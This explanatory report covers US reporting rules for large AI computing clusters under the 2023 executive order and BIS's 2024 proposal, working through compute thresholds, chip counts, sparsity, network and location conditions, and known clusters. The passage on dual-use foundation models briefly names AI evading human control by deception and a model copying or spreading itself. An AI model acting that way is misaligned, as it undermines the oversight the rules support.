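# US Government Reporting Requirements for Large AI Computing Clusters

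## What is a large computing cluster, and what did the 2023 order ask about it?

US reporting requirements for large AI computing clusters began with Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order), which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. In it, Biden told the Department of Commerce to require anyone with a very large cluster of AI hardware to report its existence, location, and computing power to the federal government. Commerce sent one mandatory questionnaire to AI companies in January 2024 and, that September, proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

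An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. The 2023 order instructed the Department of Commerce, and a company had to report only once Commerce required it to.

The government took an interest in clusters because the most capable AI models are trained on them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that before the order only AI companies knew the specifics of their largest training projects, and that the government typically learned of an advanced new model from its public announcement. Several of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI, so they knew the companies' side firsthand. Hardware is also easier to ask about than software, because chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, while data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone with access can copy.

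### Chips, operations and training runs

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic in AI models, which is mostly multiplying matrices, or large grids of numbers. AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first built to draw images and AI researchers adopted for training between about 2010 and 2012. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 500 of the largest AI systems in the world. Its criteria for AI chips include circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, very fast memory, and support for the compact number formats common in AI work. Nvidia's H100 meets these criteria, as do the TPUs that Google designs for its own use.

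Engineers rate these chips by how many arithmetic operations, such as an addition or a multiplication, they perform per second. Much of the work in a matrix multiplication takes the form D = A × B + C, which the industry counts as two operations. Commerce noted this convention in its September 2024 proposal in the Federal Register (2024). Counting the two as one would halve the reported speed.

The 2023 order left this point open. Its definitions (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023) cover "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers (the computer's version of scientific notation), and likewise for integers, or whole numbers. Read literally, "assignment" would include storing a number in memory, which chipmakers don't count in the speeds they advertise. The reason for including integers is clearer. Most AI training used floating-point numbers in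 early 2024, but Sastry and colleagues noted that this could change, because simpler number formats let a chip work faster.

A chip's speed is the number of operations it can perform each second, written OP/s. Speed depends on the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. The same chip does more operations per second with 8 bits than with 16, so a speed is ambiguous unless the number format is given. According to Pilz and colleagues, AI training moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit numbers between 2019 and 2025.

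Pilz and colleagues calculate a cluster's speed by adding up the maximum speeds that the manufacturer advertises for its chips. A cluster's actual speed is lower than this total because chips wait for data and for one another, and some break. The leading system they knew of in March 2025 was Colossus, which belonged to the AI company xAI and held 200,000 Nvidia chips. Its total was 2.0 × 10^20 OP/s with 16-bit numbers, or 10^15 (a million billion) operations per second per chip. They estimated that the hardware cost $7 billion and drew about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households use.

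A training run is the process in which an AI model learns from data. The model starts out as billions of adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. The cluster feeds it examples, calculates how far its output misses the mark, and nudges the weights to shrink the error, over and over. The size of the run is the total number of operations it uses:

total operations = speed (OP/s) × time (seconds)

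The 2023 order's general threshold for a model was a total of 10^26 operations, while its threshold for a cluster was a speed of 10^20 operations per second (OP/s). Developers need clusters because a single chip running at 10^15 OP/s would take 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips would take about 116 days if they divided the work perfectly and never paused.

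Clusters are used not only to train models but also to run finished ones in response to users' requests, which engineers call inference. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that inference already took up most AI computing, even though a single training run needs far more computing than a single answer. Large-scale inference, like training, runs on centralized, high-performance systems in data centers, so a government that counts hardware will count machines used for both.

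### Why the machines need a fast network

Ten thousand chips can only divide the work well if they can exchange results quickly. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, processes a different batch of examples, and computes its own update to the weights. The groups must combine these updates before the next step so that all copies keep identical weights. The largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, so the chips within a group must also exchange partial results during each step. These exchanges happen thousands of times in a training run, and a chip that has finished its share of the work may sit idle until the exchange is over.

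Engineers measure network speed in gigabits (billions of bits) per second, or Gbit/s. A model with 100 billion weights in a 16-bit format takes up 1.6 trillion bits. A 100 Gbit/s link transfers that in 16 seconds, while an ordinary 1 Gbit/s office connection needs about 27 minutes. Over 10,000 steps with one such transfer each, communication takes roughly two days on the fast link and half a year on the slow one. Real clusters use many links at once and compute while exchanging data, so the waits are much shorter. But a network a hundred times slower can still leave very expensive chips idle for most of the run.

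So builders put the machines close together. Definitions differ on how close they must be to count as one cluster. Sastry and colleagues use the word for any amount of computing power that works as a single system, even across distant sites, and add that AI clusters usually sit in large data centers to limit communication overhead. Pilz and colleagues require one contiguous campus. They also expect that limits on electrical power may push companies to spread a training run over several places, since the leading system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors, if the trend they found continues. Biden's order started from the narrowest of the three definitions, a single datacenter.

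### Section 4.2(a): the deadline, the purpose and the agency

Section 4.2 of the order contains the duty to report clusters. Subsection (a) gave Commerce 90 days to act, until January 28, 2024. Commerce issued its questionnaire on January 26.

The same opening sentence gives the purpose, which is to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI," including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. It also cites the law behind the demand, the Defense Production Act of 1950. That law concerns the capacity of American industry to supply the military and related needs, which helps explain the word "availability". In its 2024 proposal, Commerce connected this purpose to hardware, saying the government needed to know how many US companies were developing the most powerful kind of AI model, planned to, or had the computing hardware to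 do so.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for this work. BIS is best known for export controls, the rules on which sensitive American goods may go to which foreign buyers. Its statement of principles says these controls aim to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction and keep arms from terrorists and countries of concern. BIS also surveys American industries that matter for defense. BIS's *Industrial Base Assessments* describes a division that uses these surveys to study defense-related technologies, under its own legal powers. The AI reports belonged to this side of the bureau. The 2024 proposal would have added them to the regulations on industrial surveys, and its listed contact worked in the office that runs the surveys. Under these provisions, a cluster owner could expect a questionnaire from BIS but did not have to apply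 for a license.

### Who had to report, and what

Subsection (a) contains two separate duties, one for AI models in clause (i) and one for clusters in clause (ii).

| | Models: 4.2(a)(i) | Clusters: 4.2(a)(ii) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies that develop, or show an intent to develop, potential dual-use foundation models | Any company, person or other body that acquires, develops or possesses a "potential large-scale computing cluster" |
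| What they report | Training activities and plans; who owns and holds the model weights; physical and cyber security for both; results of safety tests and measures taken in response | The acquisition, development or possession itself, including the cluster's existence, its location and its total computing power |
| How often | "On an ongoing basis" | No interval given |

The cluster clause applies to a wider range of parties, which could include an individual, a university or a government contractor with no AI products. It does not limit reporting to clusters on American soil or to American owners, a gap that BIS later filled in its proposal by defining "covered U.S. person". The verb "develop" covers a builder whose machines may not be running yet, "acquire" covers a buyer, and "possess" covers an owner who had the cluster before the order existed.

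Sastry and colleagues point out that most AI developers rent their computing power from cloud companies, of which Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest outside China. The cloud company plainly possesses the cluster, but it is less clear whether a developer that rents an entire cluster for a year also possesses it, because the order's list of definitions does not include "possess". On the natural reading, one company would often have had to report the hardware and another the model. BIS added in 2024 that cluster owners who also develop dual-use foundation models had to report both.

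Cluster owners had little to disclose. The clause does not mention who uses the cluster, what they run on it, which chips it contains, how the owner secures it or how much electricity it draws. But the three facts follow the word "including," which in a legal text usually introduces examples rather than a complete list, so Commerce could have argued that it was allowed to ask for more.

Model developers faced a much heavier demand. The term "dual-use foundation model" is the order's own, and its definition has several parts. The model must have learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means that the training examples come from the data itself (predicting the next word of a text, for instance) and not from human labels. It must contain at least tens of billions of parameters and work in a wide range of contexts. And it must perform very well at tasks that pose a serious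 risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples of such risks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of software weaknesses;
- evading human control by deception or concealment.

A model met the definition even if it had safeguards, such as filters, that stopped ordinary users from reaching its dangerous abilities, so these safeguards did not exempt a company from the duty.

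Such a developer had to describe how it protected its training process against sophisticated attackers and how it protected the weights afterward, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. It also had to report the results of red-team testing, in which testers try to provoke a system into harmful or unintended behavior. Biden wanted these tests to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce, but he gave NIST 270 days to write it and Commerce only 90 days to start collecting reports. Until the guidance was ready, developers had to report the results of any tests they had already run on a few listed dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

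The order asked for more detail about models than about clusters, which makes sense because a model may already be dangerous, whereas a cluster only gives someone the means to train one.

### Section 4.2(b): who set the thresholds

The order's definitions do not include "potential large-scale computing cluster" or any shorter form of the phrase. What counted as large depended entirely on subsection (b), where Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for models and clusters. The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence agencies, and then update the conditions "as needed on a regular basis." The choice of officials suggests a concern with security more than commerce. The updates addressed a weakness of such thresholds that Sastry and colleagues also raise, which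 is that chips and algorithms improve, so a number that only extreme systems reach today may describe routine equipment a few years later.

Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the order's defaults applied. The default threshold for models was more than 10^26 operations in training, or more than 10^23 if the model learned primarily from biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of organisms. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model above the general threshold, but they knew of one that appeared to exceed the biological threshold. They saw the general threshold as an attempt to cover future systems.

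By default, the order covered a cluster only if it met every one of several conditions. Its machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s." Together, they also needed a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second (100 exaflops) "for training AI."

"Transitively connected" means linked directly or through other machines. If A connects to B and B connects to C, all three count together. Without the word "transitively", an owner could have argued that only directly linked machines formed a cluster, and most pairs of machines in a large data center have no direct link because traffic between them passes through switches. Using the theoretical maximum speed made the reporting requirement easy to apply, because an owner could calculate it without running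 the cluster, by multiplying a chip's advertised speed by the number of chips. A measured speed would have varied with the software and the task.

The order refers to a capacity "of" 10^20 operations per second, not above it. Sastry and colleagues read this as "more than" 10^20, and BIS wrote "greater than" in its 2024 proposal. The order also doesn't specify a number format for the operations, so the same cluster could fall above or below the threshold depending on which format its owner used to count them.

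The phrase "for training AI" is also ambiguous. If it describes what the hardware could do, the requirement covers every cluster that is fast enough, including one that only answers users' requests. If it describes what the owner does with the hardware, the requirement excludes clusters used only for inference, which may hold a large part of the country's AI computing power. The broader reading seems better, though nothing in the order settles the question. The phrase modifies "capacity," the reporting duty applies to a "potential" cluster, and Sastry and colleagues likewise describe the requirement as covering clusters that "could potentially be used" for training runs above the model threshold.

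The order used the same cluster definition again in subsection (c), to help determine which foreign customers American cloud companies would have to report to Commerce. In September 2024, BIS proposed changing the definition by dropping the single-datacenter requirement and tripling the minimum network speed to 300 Gbit/s.

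## What did the size and network thresholds mean in practice?

Biden's order and BIS's 2024 proposal define a large cluster in similar words, but small differences affect who would have had to report. The table compares the two texts, both published in the Federal Register.

| Condition | 2023 order | 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Machines co-located in a single datacenter | None |
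| Network | Transitively connected at over 100 Gbit/s | Transitively connected at over 300 Gbit/s |
| Speed | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 OP/s | Theoretical maximum greater than 10^20 OP/s |
| Purpose of the speed | "for training AI" | "for AI training" |
| Sparsity | No mention | Excluded |
| Multiply-and-add | No mention | Counts as two operations |
| Number format | No mention | No mention |

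BIS presented its version as an update and asked for public comment. Requiring a faster network and excluding sparsity, a feature that can double a chip's advertised speed, would each have narrowed the definition, while dropping the location condition would have widened it. Like Biden, BIS did not specify a number format. On Nvidia's newest chips, the choice of format alone can change the number of chips needed to reach the threshold almost ninefold.

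### How many H100s make 10^20 OP/s

The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip when Biden signed the order. The Nvidia datasheet lists the chip's faster version, the SXM, at 1,979 trillion OP/s in 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion in 8-bit numbers. Both figures have an asterisk. According to a footnote in another edition of the datasheet (Nvidia, 2024), they assume sparsity, and the speeds are half as high without it.

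Sparsity means that many of the numbers in a calculation are zero. Anything times zero is zero, so a chip can skip those multiplications if it has the positions of the zeros in advance. Nvidia's version requires at least two zeros in every group of four neighboring weights and doubles the chip's calculation rate, according to the company's account of the H100's design (Nvidia, 2022). Engineers usually create the zeros by removing the least important weights from a finished model. During training, the weights are still changing, and the chip generally has to calculate with all of them.

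Without sparsity, then, an H100 does about 0.99 × 10^15 OP/s in 16-bit numbers and 1.98 × 10^15 in 8-bit numbers. The threshold works out as follows:

10^20 ÷ (0.9895 × 10^15) ≈ 101,000 chips in 16-bit numbers

10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 chips in 8-bit numbers

Nvidia also sells a slower version of the H100 on a card that fits ordinary servers. An owner would need about 132,000 of these cards to reach the size threshold if speed is measured using 16-bit numbers, or 66,000 using 8-bit numbers.

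The sparsity problem appeared early in legal advice on the order. *The AI Executive Order*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, put the threshold at around 50,000 H100s in 16-bit numbers. A footnote shows that the firm divided by 1,979 trillion OP/s, the chip's 16-bit speed with sparsity. By the firm's figure, a client with 70,000 H100s would have had to report, but it would have fallen below the threshold if it had counted in 16-bit numbers without sparsity. The firm's answer also happens to match the correct count for 8-bit numbers, because halving the number of bits and switching on sparsity each double the speed.

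The order's text did not rule out the firm's method, though the method fits poorly with the phrase "for training AI". Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worked through the same datasheet in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* and halved the advertised speed because sparsity generally doesn't matter for training. He complained that the datasheet doesn't contain enough information to work this out and that "you just have to know". An owner who did not know, and who used the highest number on the datasheet, would have placed the threshold at about 25,300 H100s. BIS ruled out that answer by specifying "without sparsity".

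### Why "for training AI" does not settle the number format

The phrase is not enough because developers don't all train in the same number format, and training on an H100 mixes formats. According to Nvidia, the chip's hardware and software choose between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations for each layer of a model. Numbers stored in 8 bits are coarse. One of the chip's two 8-bit formats uses one bit for the sign, four for the rough size of the number and three for its digits, which leaves eight steps between one power of two and the next. To limit rounding errors, the chip multiplies in 8 bits and adds up the results in 16 or 32. Clark noted in March 2024 that several leading developers, including the company Inflection, had trained models with 8-bit numbers.

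The best clue in the text to which number format counts is "theoretical maximum", which suggests the fastest format that a developer could use for training. On the H100 that is 8-bit, which puts the threshold at 50,500 chips. An owner who trained only in 16-bit numbers could have argued that the 8-bit speed was not part of its capacity "for training AI". BIS kept both phrases in its proposal, so the proposal would not have settled the question.

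Because the order also counts integer operations, it is unclear how many of Nvidia's older A100 chips would reach the threshold. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point format. It performs 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit floating point and 624 trillion in 8-bit integers, which developers use mainly for inference. An owner would reach the threshold with about 321,000 A100s at the floating-point speed or about 160,000 at the integer speed. The smaller count is right only if 8-bit integer arithmetic is "for training AI", which is doubtful.

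The gap between formats is much wider on Nvidia's current chip, Rubin. Nvidia lists a single Rubin at 4 × 10^15 OP/s in 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10^15 in 8-bit and 35 × 10^15 in 4-bit, all without sparsity. It labels the 4-bit figure "training". A higher 4-bit figure, 50 × 10^15, assumes sparsity and is for inference. The next table shows how many chips reach 10^20 OP/s without sparsity, using floating-point speeds only.

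| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 321,000 | not available | not available |
| H100 (SXM) | 101,000 | 50,500 | not available |
| Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 | 2,900 |

The choice of number format changes the count by a factor of two on the H100 and nearly nine on Rubin. The difference is larger on Rubin because that chip is more than four times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers.

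By Nvidia's figures, a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip including everything around it. At that rate, a Rubin cluster at the threshold would need about 63 megawatts if the owner counted in 16-bit numbers, 14 in 8-bit and 7 in 4-bit. The 100-megawatt site would reach 1.6 times the threshold in 16-bit numbers and 14 times in 4-bit. By comparison, 101,000 H100s at their maximum of 700 watts each draw about 71 megawatts for the chips alone.

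### Total processing performance

BIS already had a measure that avoids most of this trouble. In October 2023, the same month as the order, it introduced total processing performance (TPP) in its export controls on chips. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100 the two formats give the same result:

16-bit: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

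8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

A chip that doubles its speed by halving the number of bits per operation has the same TPP. For example, the A100 has a TPP of 4,992 whether you use its 16-bit floating-point speed or its 8-bit integer speed.

The cluster threshold converts to TPP in the same way. 10^20 OP/s is 100 million trillion operations per second, which at 16 bits each is 1.6 billion TPP, or about 101,000 H100s. At 8 bits, it would be 0.8 billion TPP and half as many chips. Whoever writes a threshold in TPP therefore has to choose a format when setting the number, but H100 owners don't have to choose one when applying it.

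Multiplying by bit length does not always give a single figure for a chip. Rubin has 64,000 TPP in 16-bit numbers and 140,000 in 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. The export controls use the highest value across formats and exclude sparsity. Under those two rules, a threshold of 1.6 billion TPP would cover a cluster of about 11,400 Rubin chips, and every owner would calculate the same figure.

BIS did not use total processing performance (TPP), the metric in its own chip export controls, in the 2024 proposal. It may have wanted to stay close to the executive order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, but it gave no explanation.

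### How the cluster threshold relates to the model threshold

A cluster running at 10^20 OP/s reaches 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one A100 running for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations, which the cluster would perform in about two seconds.

A training run achieves only part of its cluster's theoretical maximum, and that share is called its utilization. Clark assumed 40% for a well-run project and mentioned that Google claimed about 46% for its PaLM model. At 35%, a cluster at the threshold would need 33 days to reach 10^26 operations.

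Developers can also wait longer than a month. Suppose a training run lasts 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, at 35% utilization with 16-bit numbers. The number of H100s it needs is

10^26 ÷ (0.9895 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 33,400

These chips have a combined theoretical maximum of 3.3 × 10^19 OP/s, a third of the cluster threshold. Their owner would not have had to report them as a cluster, but could still have used them to train a model above the model threshold. Even 10,000 H100s could train such a model in about 11 months.

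Even with 8-bit numbers, a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days without reaching the cluster threshold. Clark estimated that this many operations would take 34.7 million hours of H100 time at 40% utilization, or about 14,500 chips running for 100 days. Counted in 8-bit numbers, those chips reach 2.9 × 10^19 OP/s, which is again under a third of the threshold.

The threshold for models trained on biological data is lower still, at 10^23 operations. Under the assumptions of the 100-day example, 34 H100s are enough to reach it, and they fit in five eight-chip servers. Reports on clusters of 10^20 OP/s could not have helped the government find hardware that small. BIS left biological models out of the 2024 proposal and said it would cover them in a separate survey.

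A developer who trained a dual-use foundation model with more than 10^26 operations still had to report the model, whatever the size of the cluster. But a cloud company could rent that developer 33,400 H100s without having to report anything to Commerce under the cluster clause.

Conversely, a cluster above the threshold may never train a large model, which is why Heim and Koessler separate the two kinds of threshold. An owner crosses the cluster threshold just by possessing the hardware.

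For the reports described so far, meeting either the model condition or the cluster condition was enough to trigger a report, because subsection 4.2(b) of the order lists them separately. Some readers mistakenly took the two thresholds to be joined. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's commentary, treats the 10^26 figure as conditional in its discussion of clusters.

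The default test in subsection 4.2(c), on foreign customers of American cloud companies, covers a model only if its training takes more than 10^26 operations and happens on a cluster that meets the full cluster definition. A 10^26 model that a foreign customer trained on 33,400 H100s over 100 days would have fallen outside this test because the cluster was too small. The order let the Secretary of Commerce replace the test.

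It was also somewhat unclear which operations count toward 10^26. Developers usually train a model in a long first stage, called pre-training, and then train it further on smaller, more specialized datasets, which is called fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found the order unclear on whether fine-tuning counts, and recommended counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original training. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, because it usually took about 1% as much computing as pre-training and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. BIS proposed a definition of training that includes fine-tuning. By Heim and Koessler's figures, counting fine-tuning would lower the number of chips in the 100-day example by at most an eighth, far less than the choice of number format does.

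### What the network condition left out

The network condition separated chips that can work together on one training run from chips that only have the same owner. An owner could fill a data center with 12,700 servers of eight H100s each, connect them at 10 or 25 Gbit/s, and use them to answer users' requests. Together they would exceed 10^20 OP/s, but they would make a poor training cluster, and the order did not cover them. It also did not cover a network built entirely from 100 Gbit/s links, a standard speed for data center equipment, because the condition required more than 100 Gbit/s.

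Neither Biden nor BIS specified whether the network threshold applies to each link, meaning one cable between a server and a switch, or to all of a machine's network connections combined. The difference is large because AI servers often have one link per chip. A server with eight 100 Gbit/s links has 800 Gbit/s in total, which exceeds both the order's threshold and BIS's, but no single link exceeds either one.

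The word "machine" is also ambiguous. It fits a server with eight H100s well enough, but Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72 with very fast internal connections, and an owner could call the whole rack a single machine. The distinction hardly matters for Rubin, because a single chip's network capacity is six times BIS's limit. Nvidia gives each chip 0.45 terabytes per second, counting both directions, which is 1,800 Gbit/s each way.

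Whether the 100 Gbit/s limit applies to each link or to all links together matters most to an owner who wants to stay below the reporting threshold. Morrison Foerster expected the order to encourage some companies to build clusters just below the threshold, and noted that Nvidia had designed chips to fall just below the export limits. Suppose an owner has 120,000 H100s in one building, which perform about 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s in 16-bit numbers. Dividing them into two halves on paper would still leave one cluster, because the machines are transitively connected as long as one chain of fast links joins the halves. The owner would have to make every link between the halves 100 Gbit/s or slower. A thousand such links would still carry 100,000 Gbit/s together, so the halves could exchange a good deal of data. If the limit applies to each link, the halves count as two clusters, and neither is large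 enough to report.

BIS gave no reason in the proposal for raising the limit to 300 Gbit/s, and the order contains none for 100. BIS may have chosen 300 because it is midway between the link speeds of two generations of network equipment. When Nvidia compared the two chips in 2022, it used HDR InfiniBand, with 200 Gbit/s links, for the A100 cluster and the newer NDR InfiniBand, with 400 Gbit/s links, for the H100 cluster.

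This is an inference from the hardware, and BIS may have had something else in mind. The hardware does support applying the limit to each link, because a server with eight 200 Gbit/s links has 1,600 Gbit/s in total, and a limit of 300 Gbit/s per machine would exclude almost no AI cluster of either generation. The change probably had little practical effect, since an owner needed about 321,000 A100s to reach 10^20 OP/s, and few if any owners could have had that many on the older network.

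### One building, a campus or several sites

Dropping the location condition changes more. The order requires a "single datacenter" without defining the term, and large operators often put several buildings on one campus and connect them with optical fiber. A campus of four buildings with 30,000 H100s each would total about 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s in 16-bit numbers, but each building would have only 0.3 × 10^20. Under the order, the owner had to report all four buildings together if "datacenter" means a campus, but had nothing to report if it means a building.

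Under BIS's version, all machines on the campus count toward one total if a chain of links above 300 Gbit/s joins them, no matter how many buildings they occupy. This fits how developers use such campuses, where a training run can extend over several buildings.

It is harder to tell whether sites far apart count as one cluster. An owner with 90,000 H100s in each of two states could stay below the order's threshold at both sites, even if one training run used all 180,000 chips. Under the 2024 proposal, the two sites might count as one cluster of 1.8 × 10^20 OP/s. BIS's wording is inconsistent, with "networking" above 300 Gbit/s in its request for comments and "data center networking" in its draft regulation. An owner could argue that a long-distance line between two states is not data center networking, so the sites remain separate.

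If long-distance lines do count, a literal reading of the definition would make a large cloud company's whole national fleet a single cluster, including machines that never work on the same task. These companies connect their data centers with private fiber lines, many of which carry more than 300 Gbit/s. The cluster's reported total would be a poor measure of how much computing the company could put into one training run.

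Neither version mentions delay, though a limit on it would have drawn a clearer boundary. Light in a fiber takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers but less than a microsecond to travel 100 meters, and a higher-capacity line does not shorten the trip. However, developers can adapt to slow exchanges by letting each site work longer between them, and the pressure on electrical power that Pilz and colleagues describe gives some developers a reason to do so. A strict limit on delay would have missed them.

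### Where the numbers came from

Section 4.2 of the order sets the thresholds without explaining them. According to a *Time* report cited in Morrison Foerster's alert, a Biden administration official said at a briefing on the order that the model threshold would exclude existing models and probably catch the next generation. For comparison, the firm noted that the threshold is about 318 times the 3.14 × 10^23 operations used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, a figure from the paper that introduced that model. Heim and Koessler agree with Sastry and colleagues that the threshold was meant for future models. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model that a developer had officially reported above it.

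Neither the order nor BIS's proposal explains the cluster threshold. The simplest guess is that someone worked backward from the model threshold, since a cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. It could equally be a round number that was above the speed of nearly every existing system. Neither guess explains why the threshold corresponds to 11.6 days at the theoretical maximum speed when a developer may be willing to wait months.

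California's Senate Bill 1047, on the safety of large AI models, used a similar definition. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. For models trained from scratch, the bill combined the 10^26-operation threshold with a cost of more than $100 million, as Pistillo and Villalobos report. Clark estimated that 10^26 operations on rented H100s would cost about $69 million, or $104 million allowing for failed attempts, so at early 2024 prices a developer could cross both thresholds at nearly the same time.

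The legislators adopted the order's cluster thresholds of over 100 Gbit/s for networking and 10^20 OP/s for computing speed. They dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single datacenter, about two weeks before BIS published a proposal that did the same. They also replaced "for training AI" with a condition that the cluster can be used for training, so the definition includes hardware that is only used to serve users. The bill would have required cluster operators to check the identity and purpose of customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model, but it did not require reports on the clusters themselves. Its cluster definition also did not specify a number format or mention sparsity.

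## How many clusters were large enough to report, then and now?

The only official figure comes from BIS, which assessed in its September 2024 Federal Register proposal that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters. The bureau described all of them as well-resourced technology companies, although its range included zero.

BIS needed the figure to support a certification under the Regulatory Flexibility Act. The Act makes an agency analyze how a proposed rule would affect small businesses, small organizations and small local governments, unless the agency certifies that the rule won't significantly affect a substantial number of them. Commerce's chief counsel for regulation made that certification. BIS reasoned that only companies with vast computing power could cross the thresholds, whereas a small business has at most $47 million in annual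 revenue. An upper limit of 15 large companies was enough to support that argument, so BIS didn't need an exact count.

The same purpose explains why BIS counted companies and not clusters. Because the law concerns the burden on organizations, a company with six clusters counts once. The figure also combines the two thresholds, so a company could be among the 15 because it trained a large model on rented hardware, without owning a cluster. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) wrote that there were "no more than 15 companies", which is accurate but leaves out that BIS said there might be none.

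This range is wide for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. BIS had sent its questionnaire to companies it identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models, so a company that only rented out hardware may not have received one. BIS may also have been careful with confidential answers. It cited a public article by the research organization Epoch AI, not its own survey, when it wrote that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The unspecified number format could also matter, because the outside estimates for September 2024 give different answers for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers.

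### How outsiders count clusters

Epoch AI maintains the two main public datasets. Pilz and colleagues built the older one by running Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" over consecutive 12-day windows, using a language model to extract cluster names from more than 20,000 websites, and checking about 2,500 candidates by hand. This method finds clusters that owners announce, and they estimate that it captured 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, including 43% of Meta's and 20% of Microsoft's but less than 4% of Google's TPUs.

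Counting the rows of this dataset would give a wrong answer because Epoch AI enters a substantially upgraded cluster as a new one, so one site can occupy several rows. Many of the entries for planned clusters are also based on a stated power capacity and a guess about the chips. The researchers noted that they didn't know whether all the chips at one planned site, in Ellendale, North Dakota, would be interconnected. Epoch has since deprecated the dataset in favor of a database of data center sites.

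Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the newer database works. Researchers find a site through news reports, permits or company statements, then buy satellite images of it. AI data centers look much like warehouses except for their backup generators, electrical substation and large cooling units. The researchers count the cooling units and their fans, and a statistical model based on hundreds of cooling products converts these into cooling capacity. Because the electricity that chips use turns into heat, cooling capacity gives an estimate of IT power, which is the power that the computing equipment draws. The calculation then continues:

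number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of servers and network

speed = number of chips × 8-bit speed per chip, without sparsity

Epoch reports the result in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same 8-bit speed. The cluster threshold is about 50,500 H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision. At 16-bit precision, it is about 101,000 for chips that, like the H100, run half as fast in 16-bit as in 8-bit.

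At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed a water flow that converts to almost exactly the same figure. Cooling capacity is harder to estimate at other sites. Epoch once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside.

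Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its estimates of H100-equivalents are less certain because researchers often have to infer the chip type from what the owner was buying at the time. Epoch estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%.

Neither dataset shows whether a site meets the network condition. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 kilometers apart. It notes that they "may or may not be networked together". A site with enough chips may therefore contain several smaller clusters, none of which the owner would have had to report.

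### Known clusters near the threshold in 2023 and 2024

Pilz and colleagues found no operating cluster near the threshold in 2023. The fastest they knew of that June was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which reached about 14% of the threshold when computing with 16-bit numbers. The federal government had paid for Frontier, so it already knew about the cluster.

The next table lists speeds in units of 10^20 OP/s, so 1.0 is the threshold. The figures for Google's sites are based on the assumption that its chips run half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones.

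| Date | Site and owner | Hardware | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Frontier, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 38,000 AMD chips | 0.14 | no figure |
| April 2024 | Omaha, Google (one building) | TPUs equal to 40,000 H100s | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a, Meta | 24,576 H100s | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| August 2024 | Papillion, Nebraska, Google | TPUs equal to 80,000 H100s | 0.79 | 1.6 |
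| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Memphis, xAI | 100,000 H100s | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| November 2024 | Omaha, Google (two buildings) | TPUs equal to 88,000 H100s | 0.87 | 1.7 |

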